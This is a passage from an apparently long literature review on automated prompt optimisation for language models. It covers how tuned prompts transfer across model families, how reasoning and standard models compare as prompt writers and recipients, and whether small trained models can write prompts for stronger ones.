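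This is suggestive but not conclusive. GEPA also produced the prompts tuned on DeepSeek, Qwen and Haiku. Those models made illegal or unreadable moves in only 0.6% to 2.5% of their replies to the starting prompt, so almost all the feedback on their errors must have been the same general chess advice. Yet none of their prompts helped all seven other models. Luck could also explain Jev's result. If each prompt had the same 31 in 49 chance of helping each other model, at least one of the seven prompts would help all seven other models about a quarter of the time.

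The unrelated text in *Spurious Prompts* transfers poorly, which also fits the explanation, since any benefit from such text must come from how a particular model reacts to it.

Older research on prompts found by automated search, which often look like nonsense, has produced conflicting results. Lesort and colleagues cite *RLPrompt* (2022) for the finding that prompts from small models work on larger ones, while prompts from large models do worse on smaller ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found the reverse. Neither result is a good guide to how readable instructions transfer today, because the searches used models that are now several generations old and the prompts they produced don't describe the task in words.

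Researchers could test this directly by taking a prompt tuned on one model, sorting its sentences into guidance about the task and corrections of that model's habits, and running each part on the original model and on several from other families. The guidance should help most of the models, while the corrections should help mainly the original. Researchers could also tune a prompt on several families at once and keep only the changes that help all of them. If the explanation is right, that prompt should do better on a new family than one tuned on a single model, even if it does slightly worse on the models used for tuning.

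## Standard and reasoning models writing for each other

The writer and the recipient of a prompt can each be a standard model or a reasoning model. Reasoning models write good prompts for standard models, but in the fullest comparison, one standard model's prompts were about as good. Reasoning models that receive prompts gain a lot from being told rules they could not have worked out, and much less from advice on how to solve a problem. Users will find it increasingly hard to avoid reasoning recipients. According to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off.

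### Reasoning models as writers

Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model from early 2025, write prompts for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Its prompts added 8.47 points to the score of Mistral Small 2 and 8.81 to that of Mistral Small 3, while the prompts those two models wrote for themselves added 0.18 and 5.34. For Mistral Small 2, the difference between Gemini's prompts and its own is more than four standard errors, even if the two sets led to different results on 20% of the questions. For Mistral Small 3, the difference is just under two standard errors.

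These gains may be due mostly to Flash Thinking's accuracy rather than to reasoning itself. With the plain task labels, it scored 87.3%, higher than any standard model in the study.

Flash Thinking's prompts lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instructions had too many steps for Flash Lite to follow, for example when it had to track objects as people swapped them. They did not test this by simplifying the instructions, and their other results cast doubt on it as a general explanation. Both Mistral models had lower baselines than Flash Lite and still gained more than eight points from Flash Thinking's prompts. Flash Lite also gained 5.2 points from its own instructions, written with the same step-by-step template.

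The most complete comparison uses event extraction, the task of finding events in a text and identifying who or what took part in them. In *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models*, Srivastava and Yao (2025) used two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and two standard models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Each model wrote prompts for itself and the other three. The model writing the prompt was given the errors the recipient model made on a batch of examples, and it revised the general instruction and the guidelines for ten event types. A tree search explored several lines of revision and kept the prompt that did best on 100 development examples.

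The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100, on 250 new examples after a full search with 120 training examples. F1 combines the share of the recipient's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the recipient finds.

| Recipient | Starting prompt | GPT-4o writes | GPT-4.5 writes | o1 writes | DeepSeek-R1 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.33 | 26.94 | 34.75 | 30.59 | 35.79 |
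| GPT-4.5 | 14.29 | 27.31 | 35.29 | 36.59 | 36.69 |
| o1 | 15.38 | 28.57 | 36.73 | 38.71 | 37.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.00 | 31.93 | 41.98 | 42.06 | 43.75 |
| Average | 14.75 | 28.69 | 37.19 | 36.99 | 38.52 |

Srivastava and Yao conclude that reasoning models write better prompts, but most of that advantage comes from GPT-4o's poor results. GPT-4.5's prompts did as well on average as o1's and only 1.3 points worse than R1's, a small difference for 250 examples. R1 may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers ran a heavily compressed copy.

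GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differed in accuracy by only one point with the starting prompt, but by 8.5 points when compared as prompt writers. On this task, baseline accuracy would have been a poor guide to which model wrote better prompts.

The reasoning models had a clearer advantage when they had few training examples. With 15 examples and one round of revision, R1's prompts were the best for all four recipients. They averaged 22.3 on the development examples, compared with 20.1 for o1's, 18.8 for GPT-4o's and 17.6 for GPT-4.5's. With 120 examples and one round, R1, o1 and GPT-4.5 were within 0.4 points of one another.

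R1 also edited more selectively than o1. With R1 as the recipient, R1 rewrote an average of 6.7 of the ten event guidelines in each revision, while o1 rewrote 9.8. In one case, the recipient missed a participant because it did not connect "his" with Yasser Arafat. R1 reasoned that the guideline was probably clear and the mistake was the recipient's, so it left the guideline unchanged. A writer that changes a guideline after every error may fill the prompt with rules it didn't need.

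*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) condenses models' reasoning into advice that is more general than the complete reasoning Cheng and colleagues passed between models. The researchers gave these advisory prompts to other models, which answered with reasoning switched off.

| Task | Accuracy without the advice | Accuracy with borrowed advice | Pairings that improved | Pairings that got worse |
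|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's exceptions | 58.6% | 63.0% | 48 of 60 | 9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 53.5% | 56.1% | 34 of 48 | 9 |
| Predicting a program's output | 80.1% | 79.4% | 34 of 60 | 25 |
| Predicting a program's input | 66.6% | 65.8% | 32 of 60 | 25 |

The advice clearly helped with two of the four tasks. When small open models wrote the advice instead of the GPT models, average accuracy fell by 3.8 to 11.4 points on the two tasks where the researchers tried this.

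Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also had a reasoning model, GPT-5, write prompts for a standard model, GPT-4.1, but they did not test a standard model as the prompt writer for comparison.

### Reasoning models as recipients

At its low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini gained more on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks from prompts written by Llama 3.1 405B, a standard model, than from its own. The table shows how much the reasoning models in the study by Chen and colleagues gained from their own prompts.

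| Recipient | BIG-Bench Hard, baseline | BIG-Bench Hard, own prompt | Share of errors removed | Gain on Evals-Induct | Gain on the cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 85.91% | 88.81% | 20.6% | −1.03 | 3.20 |
| o3-mini, medium | 88.70% | 89.74% | 9.2% | −1.42 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 88.87% | 91.30% | 21.8% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 87.25% | 88.99% | 13.6% | −0.30 | 6.88 |

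Prompts had little room to improve scores on BIG-Bench Hard. At the medium setting, o3-mini got about 65 of 575 questions wrong with the baseline prompt, so a prompt that corrected a quarter of those errors would have added less than three percentage points. The prompt o3-mini wrote for itself raised the number of correct answers by about six. Llama's prompts could beat that by a few questions without being noticeably better.

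At the low and high settings, o3-mini's share of errors removed was close to GPT-4o's 22%, so its smaller gains in points do not show that it used its prompts less effectively.

On Evals-Induct, by contrast, the reasoning models had baselines between 74% and 85%, so each could have gained at least 15 points, but their own prompts lowered their scores by an average of 0.7 points. The 16 standard models gained an average of 1.6 points. Each of the reasoning models' losses could be due to chance, but a lack of errors to correct cannot explain why they didn't improve.

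In the event extraction study, every recipient started with a very low score. Averaged over the four writers, the reasoning models R1 and o1 gained 23.9 and 20.1 points, while the standard models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o gained 19.7 and 18.7. Srivastava and Yao conclude that reasoning models benefit more from optimisation, though only R1 is clearly ahead. *PromptFlow* (2025) reports a similar result for an optimiser of the same name, but compares only one model of each kind. The reasoning model QwQ-32B improved more than the standard model Qwen-Max at classifying text and at picking out names and similar items.

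The chess results suggest the opposite. With the starting prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per position and Muse Spark 1.2 about 8,200, and neither gained significantly from any optimiser. Four of the six recipients that answered almost immediately gained significantly from at least one. Both long-output models still failed about 68% of the puzzles, so they had plenty of room to improve.

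Lesort and colleagues did not design the study to test this pattern, which comes from reading the results of eight models. If output length were unrelated to which four models gained, there would still be about a 21% chance that neither of the two long-output models was among them. Those two models were also the strongest recipients and came from different companies than the four that gained, so length is only one of several differences. Muse Spark's baseline varied by about 1.5 points between runs, which would make a small gain hard to detect.

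### Why reasoning models may gain little

The most likely explanation is that reasoning models already work out much of the method a prompt would give them. The best evidence comes from Ariel and colleagues, who compared simple requests to think step by step with two kinds of direct answer. For the first kind, they asked for the final answer without any working. For the second, they forced one by writing the opening words of the model's reply and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens.

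Many models ignored the request and wrote out their reasoning anyway. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship tested with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 problems when asked for the answer alone. The step-by-step prompt added 2.7 points to its score with requested answers and 16.0 points to its score with forced ones. Ariel and colleagues relate the two gains by

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

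where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The prompt seemed to add little because the model was already reasoning on most of the problems. The approximation worked less well on other benchmarks, and failed on HotpotQA, where a long answer is often just a long name.

A written prompt usually contains more than a request to reason, which helps explain why event extraction was different. The expected answers in that task follow conventions that a model can't work out by reasoning. For example, one of o1's prompts includes rules to mark "retailer" instead of "the retailer", and "bankruptcy" instead of "file for bankruptcy". A reasoning model needs such rules as much as a standard one does. The sarcasm task is similar because its label is incomplete. On that task, o3-mini at its high setting rose from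 76% to 92% with its own instruction, although this is a difference of only four questions in 25.

The cipher results show that reasoning models sometimes benefit from being given a method too. Flash Thinking gained 6.9 points from its own instructions, and o3-mini gained 3.2 at its low reasoning setting but did not gain at the higher ones. The extra reasoning may have replaced what the instructions provided, but o3-mini's baselines at those higher settings were too close to 100% to tell.

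Sometimes a useful prompt exists but the search cannot find it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write prompts for the original model. Its prompts improved on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but not on the AIME mathematics problems. To find out why, they had the model answer each question 128 times with each of 16 prompts, and separated two sources of variation:

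variation in measured scores = variation from sampling answers + variation from real differences between prompts

The prompts differed in quality on IFBench, but on AIME the differences between them were smaller than the sampling noise. The optimiser originally judged each AIME prompt by one or two answers to each of 30 problems. Even with two answers per problem, or 60 in total, the noise in a score can be as large as 6.5 points, enough to hide a modest improvement. Averaging over problems also cancelled real effects, because a prompt that helped with one problem could hurt on another.

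Gao and colleagues then trained the writer on only the two AIME problems whose results depended most on the prompt. The resulting prompt also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. The recipient was not a dedicated reasoning model, but the finding raises the possibility that Luna and Muse Spark could have benefited in the chess experiments from prompts that the optimisers did not find.

There is less evidence that prompts disturb an approach that already works. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) wrote a prompt for the GSM8K arithmetic problems that told the model to use only the numbers and relationships stated in the problem, and no outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with this prompt and 93 with a simple request to think step by step. But GPT-5, tested on 1,317 problems, scored 94.00% with the rules and 96.36% with the simple request.

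GPT-5's loss of 31 problems is probably not due to chance. GPT-4o's gain is less certain because it is only four problems. Khan attributes GPT-5's errors to reading the rules too literally. A ban on common sense is an unusually harmful rule for everyday word problems, so the result is weak evidence against detailed prompts in general. Khan also lists GPT-5 as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released it, so it is unclear which version Khan tested.

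Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in prompts from several optimisers. Edits that made a prompt more complex tended to be associated with worse results in mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts, while edits that asked for step-by-step work tended to be associated with better results in logic. These associations may not be causal, since an optimiser may add complexity mainly when a task is already going badly.

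Worked examples may do more harm than instructions. Luna's 8.5-point loss in the chess study came from solved positions that gave only the correct move. Ariel and colleagues found that five examples that gave only answers cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy with requested answers fell by 5.7 points. The chess examples could have shortened Luna's reasoning too, although a model with built-in reasoning may respond differently.

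Reasoning models may also ignore some of the advice. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six of them and found that they followed 57.3% of instructions about their final response but only 15.6% of instructions about the reasoning before it. These figures may not apply directly to advice on how to solve a task, because the instructions tested were constraints on the reasoning text. If they do, a reasoning model is much more likely to follow a rule about the form of the answer than a recommended sequence of steps.

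## Whether a weaker model can write prompts for a stronger one

A weaker model can write useful prompts for a stronger one, but in most of the clear successes, researchers first trained the weaker model on the stronger one's results, which can take tens of thousands of calls. In some other studies that seem to show small models helping large ones, the small model only tested or chose prompts that a stronger model had written. A smaller model also isn't always weaker, and most of these studies compare the two models' sizes, not their accuracy.

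### Weak-to-Strong Transfer

Ge and colleagues (2025), in *WST*, trained writers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters to help recipients with 7 or 8 billion. They call the method Weak-to-Strong Transfer. It uses per-question prompts, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The writer reads a question x and drafts an instruction I for it.
2. The recipient answers the question with the instruction, giving answers y₁ to yₖ.
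3. The writer receives a reward equal to the recipient's average score minus its score without help.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer so that instructions with high rewards become more likely. The recipient does not change.

The reward is

r(I, x) = [s(y₁) + … + s(yₖ)] / k − s₀(x)

where s(y) is the score of an answer and s₀(x) is the recipient's unaided score on the same question. If the recipient solves a problem a quarter of the time alone and three quarters of the time with the instruction, the reward is 0.5. A misleading instruction earns a negative reward. The writer never has to solve the problem itself, because the reward depends only on the recipient's answers.

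Ge and colleagues report relative gains of 98% on MATH-500, 45% on GSM8K and 134% on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. The baseline is presumably the recipient's unaided score, which the reward also subtracts. If so, the recipient must have started below 51% on MATH-500 and below 69% on GSM8K. The latter is low for a model of this size, since Llama 3.1 8B scored about 77% unaided in the study by Galeone and colleagues when the format did not matter. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing the format or getting the recipient to show its working.

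The HH-RLHF figure is harder to interpret. Open-ended conversations have no answer key, so the score has to come from some rating of the replies, and a percentage gain on a rating scale depends on where the zero point is.

The comparison with untrained writers is more informative. The small writers helped only after training, and stronger writers without training sometimes lowered the recipient's score. Training doesn't change a model's size, so size cannot explain the improvement. It is less clear which strong writer the small ones beat, because Ge and colleagues name GPT-4o mini as a baseline but then discuss GPT-4o, a considerably stronger model.

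### When the recipient lacks information

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, used a similar method with Qwen2.5 7B as the writer and GPT-4o mini as the recipient, but found no significant gain on MATH-500. They suggest that the recipient already had any mathematical knowledge the writer could have learned to supply. The two studies need not conflict if the recipients in *WST* had more room to improve.

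Asawa and colleagues did find large gains on tasks that depend on unusual information. In one task, the recipient calculates a person's tax from the filing instructions. It makes a first attempt, a small Qwen model reads the attempt and gives advice, and the recipient revises its answer. In another, the recipient translates Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. They trained each writer with a cheap recipient, then used the writer unchanged with a stronger recipient. The table shows accuracy for the tax task and, for Kalamang, similarity to a reference translation, scored out of 100.

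| Task | Recipient used in training, alone and with advice | Stronger recipient, alone and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 |
| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |

Before training, the writer lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax score to 52.0%, so the same kind of small model helped only after it was trained with feedback. But the tax test had only 25 questions, so GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points amounts to between four and five questions. GPT-5 gained little on Kalamang, probably because it already had most of the knowledge that the writer had learned to supply to GPT-4o mini.

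A small prompt-writing model can also learn facts that no model, however capable, could infer from the request alone. In one experiment, each of five users wanted reviews of a particular length, which the request did not reveal. After training on scores alone, the small model could include each user's preferred length in its prompts to GPT-4o mini, and the resulting reviews scored 0.94 out of 1. GEPA, given the same number of scored attempts, barely improved on the starting prompt.

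### A small writer of reusable prompts

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write task-level prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

The writer receives ten questions with the recipient's reasoning, its answers, the correct answers and a mark for each answer. It writes one prompt, the recipient uses that prompt to answer the same ten questions, and the recipient's accuracy is the writer's reward. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer on each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning problems) and PlanBench (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks). They then tested all three writers on JustLogic, a set of logic problems that none of them had trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both far stronger models, wrote prompts from the same kind of evidence but without this training.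 The table shows the recipient's accuracy, averaged over ten prompts per writer.

| Writer | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 53.0–54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% | 55.4% |

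The trained writer beat both stronger models on the first two benchmarks and came between them on PlanBench. Even before training, its prompts helped, unlike those of the untrained writers in the two earlier studies, and on Enigmata it was only about a point behind Opus 5. Evidently, even a 9B model could use ten marked examples of the recipient's work to write helpful prompts.

On JustLogic, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts scored at least five points higher than those of any trained writer. Much of what the small writers learned was therefore probably specific to the benchmarks they were trained on, though all three still beat the untrained version.

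Part of the gains may also come simply from longer reasoning. Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b does much better when it reasons for longer, then ran it at its low reasoning setting. One of the trained writer's prompts includes instructions not to guess, to trace every step and not to reduce effort on problems that look complex. If such prompts work mainly by lengthening the recipient's reasoning, a user might get a similar gain by raising the reasoning setting. The stronger writers could have given the same advice, so the small writer's lead would still be real, but it would be less useful in practice.

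Singhal and colleagues also had the writer trained on Enigmata write for five other recipients, after showing it each one's attempts. Gpt-oss-120b, which is from the same family as the recipient used in training and has about six times as many parameters, gained 12.3 points. The skill carried over poorly to the four models from other families. GPT-5 nano gained 1.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B lost between 1.7 and 3.4.

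Qwen3.5-9B may not have been weaker than the models it wrote prompts for. Gpt-oss-20b has more than twice as many parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses fewer than four billion of them per word. At its low reasoning setting, it may well solve fewer of the puzzles than Qwen3.5-9B. This doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which are both clearly stronger than Qwen3.5-9B but wrote worse prompts on two benchmarks.

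### A small writer taught by stronger ones

A small model can also learn to write prompts from examples, without any results from the model that receives them. In *PromptTailor*, Xu and Davis (2025) trained a compressed version of Llama 3 8B on about 12,000 dialogues in which GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Grok-3-mini turned a user's request into a detailed prompt. The trained model identifies what the user wants in one call, suggests improvements in a second and writes the prompt in a third.

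Xu and Davis tested the prompts on 410 open-ended requests, such as drafting a financial report. OpenAI's o1-mini compared the recipient's replies with and without the writer's detailed prompts. With Llama 3 70B as the recipient, o1-mini rated the reply to the detailed prompt better on 232 requests, worse on 155 and equal on 23, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

The baseline weakens the result, though. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B first condensed each request into a few sentences, and the 70B model answered that version. The test therefore compares two small models as prompt writers, and the 70B model might have done better with the user's original words. The judge also rated replies partly on their structure, and the detailed prompts typically specify headings, length and layout, so its preference may reflect better organisation rather than greater accuracy.

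Smaller recipient models benefited somewhat more. Leaving out ties, the detailed prompt won 74% of comparisons with Mistral 7B, 64% with Llama 3 8B, 61% with Gemma 2 9B and 60% with Llama 3 70B. But the small writer had learned from stronger models, so even its success with the 70B model is not evidence that a weak model can write good prompts without their help. MePO, the trained 7B writer, also relied on a stronger model's judgements of what makes a good prompt.

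### Small models that only choose the prompt

Choosing a good prompt is easier than writing one, since it only requires trying the candidates on questions with known answers. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used small models to choose prompts for larger ones. ChatGPT wrote ten ways of asking for a fact, such as "What is the birthplace of [X]?", and a small model tried each one on 100 examples. GPT-3.5 then answered new questions using the prompt that had worked best for the small model.

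The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy when Llama 2 7B made the choice. Google-RE and T-REX test knowledge of facts, and Levy/Holt tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

| Prompt | Google-RE | T-REX | Levy/Holt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten candidates | 17.11% | 61.94% | 56.98% |
| Written by people | 23.00% | 61.10% | 56.76% |
| Chosen by Llama 2 7B | 26.06% | 67.63% | 58.74% |
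| Chosen by GPT-3.5 itself | 27.81% | 71.30% | 64.00% |

Cheng and colleagues report that the small model's choice of prompt gives 92% to 95% of the accuracy that GPT-3.5's own choice gives on these datasets. But an average candidate already gives 87% on T-REX and 89% on Levy/Holt. A stricter measure is the share of the possible improvement over the average candidate that the small model captured, which was 84% on Google-RE, 61% on T-REX and only 25% on Levy/Holt. Small models are thus useful for choosing among prompts for some tasks, but a capable model still has to write the candidates, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

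In one experiment, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, wrote worked examples for GSM8K and chose the best combination. GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% with these examples and 79.8% with examples that an older OpenAI model had written and chosen. Despite its size, DeepSeek-R1-8B is probably better at arithmetic than GPT-3.5, because it is a reasoning model from 2025, so this result may not show a weaker model helping a stronger one.

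### Prompts tuned on a small model

*One Model, Many Modes* tuned its prompts on a small model but used a larger one to write them. gpt-oss-20b wrote every system prompt, and Qwen3-1.7B only produced sample replies so that the search could keep prompts that changed Qwen3-1.7B's behaviour. gpt-oss-20b was somewhat smaller than the two final recipients, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, but far more capable than the tuning model.

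On a five-point scale, the small model's prompts raised the novelty of Qwen3-30B-A3B's replies by 2.97 points and their diversity by 2.62, while quality fell by 0.45. Prompts from a full search on Qwen3-30B-A3B itself scored 0.29 points lower on novelty and 0.22 lower on quality than the small model's, so the cheaper search did no worse on either measure. However, this comparison covers only one search per model on one set of creative tasks.

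Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result for accuracy. Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3-8B also helped the stronger GPT-4.1 mini. In the chess study, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with a prompt tuned on a weaker model, Jev 1.13, but Gemini 3.5 Flash had written that prompt.

An older study comes closer to testing whether a weaker model can write prompts for a stronger one. In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J (6 billion parameters) write and test short prompts, then gave the best ones to GPT-3 (175 billion). On a set of simple arithmetic tasks, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 28.4% without a prompt to 62.1% with GPT-J's prompts, compared with 76.0% when the prompt stated the correct rule. GPT-J's prompts also beat human-written ones on two of four sentiment classification datasets.

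GPT-J was much less useful on ten language tasks, where its prompts raised GPT-3's score only from 7.7% to 11.7%. The correct instruction would have raised it to 37.6%. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-J rarely recovered the right instruction for a task it could not do even when told the rule. If the weak model fails with every prompt, its results cannot be used to identify a good one. Using the stronger recipient's results instead would remove this obstacle, because the search would then depend on what the recipient can do.

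### The price of feedback

Feedback from the recipient can make up for a weaker writer, but it takes many calls. Singhal and colleagues' training produced 12,800 prompts for each benchmark. Testing each prompt on ten questions requires about 128,000 answers from the recipient, over 30 times as many as Zhou and Cheng's version of GEPA used. Before training, Singhal and colleagues also ran the training questions at least ten times to remove those on which better prompts made no difference. Asawa and colleagues put a typical run at 32,000 calls and estimate that these would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model as the recipient, so they trained with cheaper ones.

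Training a small writer makes most sense when someone will use it repeatedly or when the task depends on information that only feedback can supply. For a single ordinary task, a strong untrained writer is usually simpler, and it may also find strategies that a trained small one misses. PlanBench's original task accepted plans of any length, so the recipient could safely put every block on the table and start again. The stronger writers found this shortcut, but the 9B writer never did, even after training on that task. Singhal and colleagues then switched the final test to a version that accepts only the shortest plans, which probably favoured the small writer because many of its prompts already asked for short plans.

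None of these studies gave a much stronger writer the same training, so the small writers did better partly because only they had been trained for the task. The results therefore do not show that a writer's strength stops mattering once it has feedback. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been trained on Enigmata for as long as Qwen3.5-9B was, it might have written the better prompts there too.
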